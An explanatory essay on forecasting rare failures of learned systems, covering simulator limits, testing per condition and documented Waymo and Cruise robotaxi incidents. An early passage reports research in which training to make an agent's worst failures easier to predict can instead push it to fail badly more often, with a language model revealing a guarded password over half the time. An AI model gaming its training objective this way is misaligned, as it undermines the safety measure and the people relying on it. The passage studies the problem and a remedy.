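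Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors to several causes. Chance affects which scores end up in the test set, and the highest scores may follow a curve instead of a straight line. The forecast can also be much too low if the test set lacks a rare kind of input that appears in deployment. They demonstrate this with an agent that must reach a goal on a grid while avoiding traps. About 0.15% of the layouts contain many traps, and the rest contain none. A test set of 96 layouts has an 87% chance of including no layouts with traps, while a deployment of 1,920 has a 94% chance of including at least one. A line fitted to a test set without traps describes only how the agent behaves on layouts without them.

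Drawing the line better can't fix this if the agent's scores on common layouts contain no information about its scores on rare ones, so Schwarzer and Niekum changed the agent. They repeatedly split a large set of training inputs at random into a small test part and a large deployment part, measured the forecast's error, and adjusted the network to reduce the squared error.

An agent could make its worst failures easier to predict by failing badly more often. In one version of the experiment, where a language model had to keep a password secret, the squared error of the predictions fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The researchers prevented this in their main experiments by blocking the part of each update that would directly raise a score.

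With this restriction, training reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password task and 14 on the grid, so the error itself fell by factors of about eight and four. The new objective clearly helped in the password task, where fine-tuning the model only to lower its risk reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six. The grid results are less clear, because training only to maximise return reduced the squared error by a factor of 15. The new objective did better there only after the researchers also applied a simple correction to the forecasts, which raised its factor to 52, compared with 26 for training only to maximise return.

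The training sets in both tasks included the rare kinds of input, and the researchers tested the agents on new examples of the same kinds. On the toxic WildChat prompts, where nobody had designed the rare cases, a gentler form of the training reduced the total squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out sets. This is encouraging evidence that developers can make the risk from kinds of input in the training data easier to predict. Developers can infer little from it about kinds of input that are also missing from the training data.

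### Situations that neither the tests nor the simulator contain

Suppose a car always crashes at a certain kind of temporary tram crossing, which comes up once in ten million trips. A fleet making a million trips a day would have this crash about every ten days. If the simulator lacks such crossings, the car's simulated results would be the same as if it handled them perfectly. No calculation based on those results can show whether the car crashes there, whether it uses importance sampling, splitting or extrapolation.

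The simulator is already right about all but one trip in ten million, so making it more realistic doesn't solve the problem. Schwarzer and Niekum prove a similar result for forecasts. If the deployment is large enough, two distributions of inputs that are almost identical by standard measures can still have very different highest scores.

Random trips in ordinary use do cover such situations, because they include the tram crossing as often as it really occurs. The 3/N bound therefore applies even to dangers nobody has thought of, as long as later use resembles the test trips, but N is then the number of real trips. The total failure rate is at most the failure rate in situations the simulator contains plus the share of trips that include something it lacks. Suppose simulation correctly puts that failure rate at one in a billion, and engineers find nothing that the simulator lacks in a million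 real trips. The share of trips that include something it lacks could still be three in a million, so the bound on the total failure rate is about 3,000 times the simulated rate, and more simulation won't lower that bound.

Developers can collect real trips by putting a few cars into service first. Kalra (2017), in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, told a committee of the US Congress that there was no proven, practical way to establish the safety of self-driving cars before widespread use. She suggested that regulators exempt a small number of vehicles from existing standards and raise the limit once those vehicles had proved safe. This exposes fewer people to an unknown risk, but evidence accumulates slowly. A hundred cars making 20 trips a day would need about four years to complete three million trips, which would put the bound on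 the probability of failure at one in a million per trip if nothing went wrong. By then, the developers would probably have changed the software many times.

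## Testing one policy on a highway and at a dense urban intersection

Three million trips without a crash are good evidence of safety only on the kinds of road where the cars drove. If nearly all of those trips were on highways, they would provide little evidence about how the same policy handles a crowded city intersection.

The table compares the two settings, using typical values and the speeds from the earlier braking example.

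| | Highway | Dense urban intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 30 m/s | 10 m/s or less |
| Road users | Perhaps ten nearby, nearly all cars and lorries going the same way | Dozens, including pedestrians, cyclists and buses, from every direction |
| Hidden areas | Beyond lorries, bends and hilltops | Behind parked cars, buses and buildings, often a few metres away |
| Who goes first | Usually clear, except where lanes merge | Often unclear, so people use glances and gestures |
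| Time to react | 3.1 seconds for a stopped car 150 metres ahead | 0.4 seconds for a pedestrian who steps out 10 metres ahead |
| Severity of a crash | High, since a car has nine times as much energy as at 10 m/s | Lower for people in cars, but high for pedestrians and cyclists |
| Dynamics that matter most | Grip, braking distance and the movements of the car ahead | What other people will do, and how they respond to the car |

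The reaction times are the time left after allowing for braking on a dry road. In town, the car needs 6.4 of the 10 metres to stop, which leaves 3.6 metres in which to notice the pedestrian and start braking. On the highway, it needs 57 of the 150 metres, which leaves 93.

Whether a policy can tell who goes first depends partly on what it observes. Gilbert and colleagues point out that a self-driving car at a four-way stop might consider only its distance from other vehicles. Human drivers also use pedestrians' gaze, hand gestures, horns and shared knowledge of the signs. A policy without this information may do well on a highway, where there are no pedestrians.

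### Habits that don't transfer

Stopping when unsure is usually a good response at an urban intersection. Other drivers expect cars to stop there, and at 10 m/s they can brake within a few metres. On a highway, a stopped car is an obstacle that others approach at 30 m/s. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a driverless taxi that stopped in a freeway lane after a routing error sent it there. A car trying to pass the taxi then hit a pickup truck.

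Steering habits learned in town can be just as dangerous on a highway. A car turning with radius R accelerates sideways at v²/R, so a swerve that requires a gentle 1 m/s² at 10 m/s requires 9 m/s² at 30 m/s. Tyres on dry asphalt can supply only about 7.8 m/s², so a policy that turned the wheel as far at 30 m/s as it had learned to in town would skid.

A policy trained on highways also has trouble in town. On a highway, it can ignore most things beside the road because people rarely cross there, but in town a child on the kerb may be in front of the car a second later. The policy might also have learned to pull out only into gaps of at least 60 metres. At a busy junction, such a gap may never come, and the car would block everyone behind it. Gilbert and colleagues warn that defensive driving can disrupt traffic at intersections even when the car is physically safe.

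In each of these cases, the policy is under-sensitive to the kind of road it is on.

### How the mix of roads can reverse a ranking

Suppose two new policies, A and B, have the crash rates per million kilometres in the first two rows below. The other rows give their overall rates for three mixes of driving.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.1 (one per 10 million km) | 0.2 (one per 5 million km) |
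| Town | 10 (one per 100,000 km) | 5 (one per 200,000 km) |
| 99% highway | 0.199 | 0.248 |
| 98% highway | 0.298 | 0.296 |
| 50% highway | 5.05 | 2.60 |

A policy's overall crash rate is h times its highway rate plus (1 − h) times its town rate, where h is the share of distance driven on highways. Policy A has the lower overall rate only when h is above 98.04%, so a developer could make either policy look safer by choosing where to drive the test miles. Even with 99% of the distance on highways, half of A's crashes happen in town.

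Which policy does less harm also depends on how bad the crashes are. If a highway crash does five times as much harm as one in town, A does less harm overall when highways make up more than 91% of the distance.

With separate rates, the developer can also see the option of using A on highways and B in town. If the car can switch between them safely, this combination would have 0.149 crashes per million kilometres at 99% highway driving, fewer than either policy alone.

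### A test for each combination of conditions

Testers should start by writing down the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the developers intend the system to work. A taxi service that closes in snow doesn't need a policy that drives well in snow, but testers still need to check what the car does if snow starts during a trip or a routing error takes it onto a road outside the domain.

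The next step is to list the factors that vary within the domain. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) uses five: rural or urban surroundings, four seasons, three kinds of weather, day or night, and whether the car shares the road with other cars or with animals. One choice for each factor defines a cell, so there are 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 96 cells. Some cells, such as those with snow in summer, hardly matter. Each cell differs from 8 others in one factor, from 24 in two and from 34 in three.

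The number of cells grows quickly as factors are added. Ten factors with three settings each give 59,049 cells, but only 20 of them differ from a chosen baseline in one factor, and 180 differ in two. Testers can therefore change factors one at a time, then in pairs, and add larger combinations where they suspect a problem.

Tests also need to combine changes, because real crashes often involve several difficulties at once. *Real-Time Driver Safety Scoring Through Inverse Crash Probability Modeling* (2026) analyses 213,003 American crash records and finds two or more risk factors in 87% of the crashes. It puts the risk at 4.5 times the baseline when a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user is on an urban road in the dark. These figures are rough, because the list of risk factors includes rush hour, which didn't raise the risk, and because crash records don't show how often people drive in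 the same conditions without crashing.

Testers have to use exactly the same policy in every cell to combine the results into an overall rate. When they compare policies, they should also use the same routes and random seeds for each, as Mallak and Maalouf did, so that no policy gets easier runs by chance.

Each cell needs its own margin of error. After 100 runs without a failure, the failure rate in that cell could still be as high as 3% under the 3/N rule. Testing many cells also makes some look bad by chance. If a policy failed 5% of the time in all of 67 cells, and testers ran it 100 times in each, the worst cell would typically have about 11 failures. Testers should repeat the worst cells with fresh runs before concluding that those conditions are especially dangerous.

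If failures are as rare as policy A's highway crashes, 100 runs per cell would find none, and testers would need importance sampling or splitting within each cell. Whatever method they use, they should publish the results for the worst cells next to the average, because readers can't work them out from the average.

### Changing up to three factors at once

Mallak and Maalouf trained policies to drive from camera images in VISTA, a simulator that builds its scenes from recordings of real drives. Most of the policies were trained on a rural road on a dry summer day, with cars on the road. They then changed as many as three factors and ran 100 episodes per configuration, each lasting at most 200 steps, or just under seven seconds.

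The table shows how far success fell, averaged over policies, relative to the environment each policy had trained in.

| Change | Average drop |
|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31% |
| Day to night | 31% |
| Cars to animals | 10% |
| Dry to rain | 7% |
| Rural to urban, and day to night | 29% |
| Spring to summer, and day to night | 81% |

The drops caused by separate changes don't simply add together when the changes are combined. Moving to town at night caused a slightly smaller drop than either change alone, while changing the season and the time of day together was disastrous. Season alone usually mattered less, with a drop of 10% from summer to autumn. The drop from autumn to spring was 85%, but the one autumn-trained policy the researchers describe learned from a single recording, so this may reflect too little training data more than the season.

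Their best policy shows the same pattern. It used image features from BLIP-2, a large model pre-trained on pictures and text. It succeeded 92.1% of the time in the countryside at night, 60.6% in town by day and 84.8% in town at night. If the losses from driving in town and driving at night had added up, its success rate in town at night would have been about 53%.

Mallak and Maalouf suggest that city lighting may make important edges visible again at night. Alternatively, the night-time recordings may happen to follow easier streets. Testers could distinguish between the two explanations by simulating the same street by day and by night.

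This policy succeeded 88.5% of the time on average across 15 changed environments, but only 60.6% of the time in the worst one, an ordinary dry summer day in town that was just one change away from its training environment. Its average was slightly higher with three changes (89.8%) than with two (87.6%), though only three environments had three changes. In one of them, a snowy rural road with animals, it succeeded 98.7% of the time. The number of changes is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, and testers need to know which factors changed.

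A similar policy without pre-trained features fell further, from 100% with no changes to 63%, 56% and 49% with one, two and three changes. Pre-trained features clearly helped, but BLIP-2 took about 2.4 seconds per decision, in which time a car at 30 m/s would travel 71 metres. Features from a smaller model, DINO, averaged 84.0% and took about 0.04 seconds, so a developer would have good reason to choose DINO for highway driving despite its lower score.

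### Training in more than one environment

Adding a second training environment raised the best policy's success rate in town during the day from 60.6% to 70.1%. The new data came from a rural road at night, so the policy improved in town without training on any urban driving. Its success rate in the original training environment fell only from 100% to 98.3%.

The gain is uncertain because, if each figure came from 100 independent pass-or-fail runs, its 95% margin of error would be nearly ten points, about as large as the improvement. Testing both policies on the same routes reduces that uncertainty, though it is hard to know by how much. Other results got slightly worse, including the one for rainy urban days, which fell from 80.7% to 78.7%.

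The researchers then added urban daytime driving as a third training environment. The success rate in town by day with animals was 87.5%, compared with 63.6% for the policy trained only in the countryside. This gain was larger, as one would expect from training in the test setting itself.

Harder training conditions may also help. After one change in conditions, a policy trained on a snowy winter road succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 65% for one trained on the same amount of summer driving. After three changes, the rates were 40% and 36%. The winter policy may have had an easier test after one change, because the two policies faced different test conditions.

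The experiment doesn't test driving on a highway or through an intersection. At 10 m/s, a seven-second episode covers less than 70 metres, and 100 episodes are unlikely to reveal a failure that happens once in 10,000. The results are good evidence that surroundings and lighting can matter more than rain, at least for policies of this kind, but they are only weak evidence of how often any of these policies would crash.

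### A few intersections can give the wrong answer

Researchers often compare training methods on one or two standard scenarios. Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues examined how well this works for traffic lights in *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They tested four learning methods and two conventional ones, which published work had already compared, on 164 intersections from Salt Lake City, weighting the intersections by how common each type is.

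The score was the average delay per vehicle relative to a simple fixed timetable, so lower is better. At a single intersection in Ingolstadt, Germany, a learning method called IPPO scored 0.84, or 16% less delay than the timetable. Across the Salt Lake City intersections, it scored 1.7, or 70% more delay, and came last. Both conventional methods, one of which was just a better-tuned timetable, beat all four learning methods.

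The researchers trained a separate model for each intersection, so their result is about the reliability of a training method. A single policy for all 164 intersections might do better or worse. They also caution against concluding from the result that learning is unsuitable for traffic lights. The result is strong evidence that a convenient test case can reverse a ranking, because the same thing happened in simpler tasks. Four learning methods all had perfect scores on the standard version of a pole-balancing task, but their scores differed when the researchers tested 576 versions.

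To reduce the number of tests, Jayawardana and colleagues tried grouping similar intersections and testing one from each group. This gave reasonably accurate averages with half as many tests. It is riskier for finding rare failures, because a method may perform quite differently at an unusual intersection than at the one representing its group. They also recommend publishing a performance profile, a curve that shows how a method's scores are distributed over all the intersections. The curve makes it easy to spot a method that has a good average but does terribly at a few intersections.

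*IntersectionZoo* (Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests one policy in many places. It contains 16,334 intersections from ten American cities and about a million traffic scenarios, which vary in features such as lane layout, slope, temperature and traffic. The policy controls the acceleration of some of the cars (a third of them in the main experiments). Its objective is to reduce the emissions of all traffic without reducing the number of vehicles that get through.

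The researchers trained policies with four common algorithms on 282 intersections in Salt Lake City and, separately, on 621 in Atlanta. Even in the city where they were trained, policies from all four algorithms failed at many intersections, where emissions were higher or fewer vehicles got through than with simulated human drivers. Policies from two of the algorithms also did poorly when trained in Salt Lake City and tested in Atlanta. In another test, the policies had seen every value of every factor in training, but not in the combinations tested, and the simulated human drivers did better in almost all cases.

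These failures waste fuel and time but do not cause crashes, because fixed rules in the benchmark keep the cars apart. If a policy lets fewer vehicles through, the benchmark sets its emission benefit to zero, so a slight delay and a long traffic jam can get the same score.

### What standards ask developers to document

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example because a camera system works poorly in low sun. It classifies scenarios by whether they are known to developers and whether they are hazardous, and requires developers to reduce both known and unknown hazards. ISO 34502 describes how to evaluate automated driving scenario by scenario, and separates difficulties in perception, surrounding traffic and vehicle control. UL 4600, an American standard, requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence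 that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It doesn't prescribe specific road tests or pass marks.

UN Regulation No. 157 is more specific, but it covers only automated lane keeping on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing directions. It originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment that took effect in 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h. Approval under this rule is evidence about conditions like those in the highway column of the first table, but it provides hardly any evidence about the urban intersection.

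Documentation can make such limits visible. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) proposes a public document that developers update for as long as a system is in use. The document's evaluation section describes the test environment, including the range of each simulator parameter, and gives the results. Developers also have to explain how far those results support conclusions about real use, which safety standards apply, and how they checked that the system meets them. In the earlier white paper, Gilbert and colleagues also ask for the number, types and range of simulated environments, so that regulators can check the learned behaviour.

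A Reward Report lists events that require an update, and a move from city streets to freeways would be an obvious one. The report would also be a natural place for a table of results for each combination of conditions, but the proposed questions don't explicitly require one. A developer could describe every parameter range in detail and still conceal, by publishing only one average, that the policy fails on urban roads at night.

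### Do simulated results predict real roads?

Most of the evidence in such a table would come from simulators and may not transfer to real roads. Mallak and Maalouf list the lack of real driving as a limitation. Jayawardana and colleagues acknowledge that errors and gaps in their data may make IntersectionZoo's scenarios differ from the real intersections. OpenPilot's simulated failure rate was hard to reconcile with its record on the road.

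The errors probably differ from cell to cell. On a highway, a simulator mainly has to reproduce tyres, brakes and drivers following one another. At an intersection, it has to reproduce how a pedestrian reacts when a car edges forward, which is much harder to model.

Suppose a simulator predicts highway crashes accurately but makes pedestrians too cautious, so it produces only a fifth of the true number of urban crashes. Policy A would appear to have 2 urban crashes per million kilometres instead of 10, and B would appear to have 1 instead of 5. For a fleet that does 95% of its driving on highways, the simulated overall rates are 0.195 for A and 0.24 for B, so A looks safer. The true rates are 0.595 and 0.44, so B is safer. The simulator ranks the policies correctly in each setting but gets the overall ranking wrong, even though it underestimates urban crashes by the same factor for both.

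There is good reason to distrust overall crash rates from simulation, and comparisons between highway and urban results also need caution. Comparing two policies in the same setting is more reliable, unless one of them exploits a quirk of the simulator. A simulated failure can be useful even when the crash rate is wrong. If a policy drives into a parked bus in simulation, engineers can recreate the scene on a test track to find out whether the fault is real.

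Developers can check a simulator by comparing how often something more common than crashes, such as hard braking, happens in matching simulated and real conditions. If a car brakes hard once every 100 kilometres, measuring the rate to within 20% takes about 96 events, or 9,600 kilometres of real driving per cell. That is practical for a few dozen cells. These should include some that look easy in simulation, because checking only the cells that look worst would not reveal dangers missing from the simulation. Hard braking is an imperfect substitute for crashes, since a car that fails to detect a pedestrian doesn't brake for them.

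### Crash data from real streets

Real crash data avoid the simulator's errors but are missing for many driving conditions. By the end of June 2026, the taxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Its published comparison with human drivers covers surface streets and excludes freeways from the human benchmark. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, found 1.28 Waymo crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) notes that the study's data contained no highway driving. Neither comparison can show whether these cars are safer on a freeway than in town.

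Waymo does publish separate results for each city. The table gives crashes with a reported injury per million miles.

| City | Miles driven | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 |

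The human rate in San Francisco is more than three times the rate in Phoenix, so a comparison with one national average would be misleading. Chance can also strongly affect the rates from smaller samples. Atlanta's rate corresponds to about seven crashes, and its 95% interval is roughly 0.3 to 1.7 per million miles, which includes the rates of all the other cities.

No Waymo crash in Atlanta caused a serious injury. By the 3/N rule, 8.6 million miles without one put the upper bound on the rate of such crashes at about 0.35 per million miles. That is above the human benchmark of 0.22, so the Atlanta record alone doesn't yet show that the cars are safer on this measure. In Los Angeles, where the cars also had no such crash, the bound is about 0.04 against a benchmark of 0.15, so the evidence there is much stronger.

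The choice of crashes and benchmark can also change which city looks best. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports that the IIHS found Waymo's crash rate to be 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below it in Los Angeles and only 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher. In Waymo's own injury data, San Francisco has the largest reduction of those four cities, at 90%. The IIHS counted crashes that would probably have been reported to the police, with or without injuries, and its data end in 2024. Waymo adjusts its benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive. Both sets of results favour Waymo overall.

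According to an earlier version of Waymo's page, the company can't compare day with night because the available figures for human mileage are annual averages. Darkness sharply reduced success in Mallak and Maalouf's simulations, but these road data can't show whether it does the same for Waymo's cars. The data also can't show the effect of significant snow, because Waymo's cities don't have any.

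The data do separate crashes by type. Waymo had 15 crashes with a reported injury in collisions between vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the 404 the benchmark predicts. It had 88 in front-to-rear collisions, 48% fewer than the predicted 169. These figures count crashes regardless of fault, and in many of the front-to-rear collisions another driver ran into the Waymo.

Companies that don't publish their mileage can't be compared this way. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) includes them by comparing each crash type's share of all crashes, but shares are easy to misread. By Waymo's figures, front-to-rear collisions make up about 17% of the injury crashes the benchmark predicts and 48% of those Waymo's cars had. Waymo's cars have these collisions at half the benchmark rate, but the share is nearly three times as high because their other crashes are even further below the benchmark.

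For the same reason, the overall reduction of 82% may not apply to freeways. Much of it comes from intersections, which freeways don't have, and freeway drivers spend most of their time following other vehicles, a situation in which Waymo's measured advantage is smaller.

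## Rare failures of deployed systems: robotaxis and language-model agents

In November 2026, California banned Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways because they kept driving into construction zones. On surface streets, the taxis have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A fleet can have a low crash rate and still have a serious fault if the fault matters only in situations that most trips don't include.

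A robotaxi combines neural networks, which may detect pedestrians or predict what other drivers will do, with maps, rules written by engineers, and remote staff who respond to the car's requests for help. An incident therefore need not be the fault of a learned policy. Some incidents have mixed causes, but sometimes a model is clearly to blame. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* describes a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, that hit the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. Cruise blamed a model that had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of a normal bus and had rejected correct laser measurements.

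### A pedestrian under a Cruise car

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The engineering firm Exponent investigated the crash for Cruise. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the robotaxi had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car. But after hitting her, it classified the impact as a side collision, so it pulled over instead of stopping where it was.

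A Cruise robotaxi drove about 20 feet at 7.7 miles per hour with a woman underneath, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. She had dropped out of view of its laser sensor. A location error also kept the car from detecting that it was already in the lane next to the curb, where it had no reason to move.

Pulling over gets a damaged car out of traffic, so it is probably the right response to most minor collisions, but it is disastrous when somebody is lying under the car. Cruise recalled the collision-detection software, which was in 950 vehicles according to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The company updated its supervised test cars and promised to repair the driverless ones before they returned to service.

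California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the state believed the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the next morning. Many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs, and the company then cut 24% of its workforce (Koopman, 2024).

### Cars that stopped for school buses and then drove on

In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a school bus and then drove past it while its lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, traces this to an older feature and a later software change. The feature was meant to keep the cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated August 20 then changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a waiting car as blocking the bus and moved it to clear the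 way.

The feature had caused no such trouble before the release, so testing it alone would probably not have revealed the problem. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first violation it knows of happened on September 22. By November 17 it had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that waiting for the bus took priority. Police had issued 12 citations, and there had been no collisions. Schools in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations, including one in which a student was still crossing the road. In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer said the updates had made the cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses.

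The violations continued after the November fix. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and prompted a remote human assistant in Michigan to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation board. Human drivers in five other vehicles also passed the bus. The car had behaved correctly until the assistant gave the wrong answer, which the fix couldn't have prevented.

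In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations it knew of had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and not every violation leads to a citation.

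### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for an answer. That works well when one signal fails, but at about 5 p.m., requests from across the city began to arrive faster than the assistants could handle, and some cars stayed stopped at intersections waiting for a reply.

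Waymo (2026) told California's utilities commission that 829 of its cars drove in the area affected by the power outage between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. It said that more than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. City officials said that people had to move more than 60 cars by hand (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

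Waymo points out that not all of these stops happened at dark signals. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four dark signals crossed. But a few hundred stationary cars can do a lot of harm in a city already gridlocked. The surge also delayed answers on the hotline that firefighters and police use to reach the company, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

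Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as having a power cut, so that cars there don't need to ask for confirmation.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix once on April 11, 2026, and five times on April 19. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), some cars failed to recognise the construction zone and some gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, and the two causes may have occurred together.

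The company took its cars off freeways and recalled 3,871 vehicles. New software recognized construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the cars when they might be in one. Freeway service resumed on June 25.

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's robotaxis from freeways on November 11. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo also stopped freeway service in other states and filed another recall, but was still working on a remedy. A summary of the filing in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* lists eight incidents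 in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9.

Waymo says none of the freeway incidents caused a collision, but a second recall on the same day followed a crash at an intersection where police were directing traffic. A human driver would remember an officer's directions after losing sight of the officer, but The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the car followed them only until something hid the officer from view.

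Flooded roads led to another recall. On higher-speed roads, a car that detected water too deep to cross might slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Better detection alone wouldn't fix this, because the car had already detected the water.

### Why one rare condition can affect a whole fleet

Suppose each of 1,000 taxis breaks down on one day in 1,000. If the breakdowns are independent, about one taxi breaks down each day, and few people notice. If they all have the same cause, such as a power cut that happens on one day in 1,000, the average is still one breakdown a day, but all 1,000 taxis stop on the same day.

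A shortage of remote assistants makes this worse. Suppose each of the 1,000 taxis normally drives for an hour between requests for help, and each request takes one minute to answer. About 16 assistants are then busy at any time, so a staff of 30 is enough. Now suppose that in a power cut each taxi, acting as cautiously as its designers intended, asks for help after only ten minutes of driving. The 30 assistants can answer 30 requests a minute, so each taxi gets an answer once every 33 minutes on average. It spends ten of those minutes driving, one with an assistant and 22 waiting. About 670 of the 1,000 taxis are therefore stopped in the road at any time, waiting for an assistant.

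Stopped cars can also block each other. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis blocked others during the San Francisco power cut, and that such a jam is hard to clear for a system that treats each car as independent. About 20 Cruise cars had caused a similar jam when they lost their connection to the company's remote operations centre.

Cars in a fleet can also make the same mistake because they run nearly the same software. If one car misreads a row of cones, the next will probably misread it too. Waymo's 13 construction-zone events in April and May happened on only three days. Human drivers are less likely to repeat one another's mistakes because they have different habits and experience.

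Shared software also lets a company correct a whole fleet faster than any government could retrain its human drivers. Waymo updated every car within 12 days to fix the school-bus problem, and it can take all of them off freeways at once.

### How the incidents fit with the crash rates

Waymo's reported 82% reduction in injury crashes covers only surface streets. Its crash rate is still falling, according to an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled last year, but it also put more cars on the road.

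These figures don't conflict with the incidents, because they count crashes rather than driving errors. A car that drives past a school bus without hitting anyone adds no crash to the count, and its miles slightly lower the crash rate. Conversely, a crash counts whether or not any driver could have avoided it. In January 2026, for example, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The company reported minor injuries, and NHTSA is investigating.

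A rough calculation shows that Waymo's cars could be much safer than human drivers overall and still be unacceptably dangerous to road workers. The reports above describe 24 entries into closed freeway lanes or construction zones. If each had a 1% chance of killing a road worker, the expected number of deaths would be 0.24. Human drivers, at the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, would cause about three deaths over the 271 million miles Waymo had driven by June. Even this comparison favors Waymo, because it uses all of the company's miles, and the fair comparison is with its freeway miles alone. Those must be a small part of the total, since Waymo launched freeway service only in 2025 and has halted it twice.

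### Koopman's case for taking remote assistants seriously

Philip Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues that companies will never train away all the rare situations that cause failures. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he defines an edge case as anything that is missing from the training data or appears in it too rarely. It may be an unusual combination of ordinary things. A car should stop at a stop sign on a fixed pole and then go, even if somebody is leaning on the pole. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign around.

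Like the online essay on long tails, Koopman holds that there are too many such situations to fix one at a time. He concludes that robotaxis will need remote assistants for a long time, and that safety then depends on four things:

- The car recognises that it needs help.
- The assistant understands the scene, including what happened before the request.
- The assistant has enough time and control to resolve the problem.
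- Somebody has guarded against the assistant's mistakes, because the car usually can't correct them.

The incidents fit this list well. Cars that drove into construction zones failed at the first point. In the power cut, the assistants had too little time. In Austin, an assistant gave a wrong answer. The first point may be the hardest, because a learned system can be confident and wrong in situations missing from its training data.

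His definition of an edge case is less convincing. He holds that any mistake without an equipment defect is an edge case by definition, so no incident could count against the claim that edge cases cause the mistakes. The definition also fits the school-bus failures poorly. They began with a software release, and nothing suggests that the cars had less experience of buses after the release than before it. More recordings of school buses might not have been the best remedy, because the problem was two features that interacted badly.

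Koopman's warning that fixes may not hold is better supported, because violations continued after both the school-bus and the construction-zone fixes. He suspects that end-to-end learning, in which one network turns camera images into driving decisions, makes bad behavior hard to remove. He acknowledges that this is speculation, and Waymo's school-bus report describes separate features for prediction and for priority vehicles.

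Waymo describes a smaller role for remote assistance. It says its cars can handle most dark traffic signals confidently, and that they requested confirmation as a precaution dating from its early deployment. It is now adapting that precaution to a larger fleet. Waymo told the utilities commission that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issues that new rules should address. At a city hearing in March, however, a manager took full responsibility for the communication gaps on the evening of the power cut. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked less like a software failure than an "operational management failure", and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having problems.

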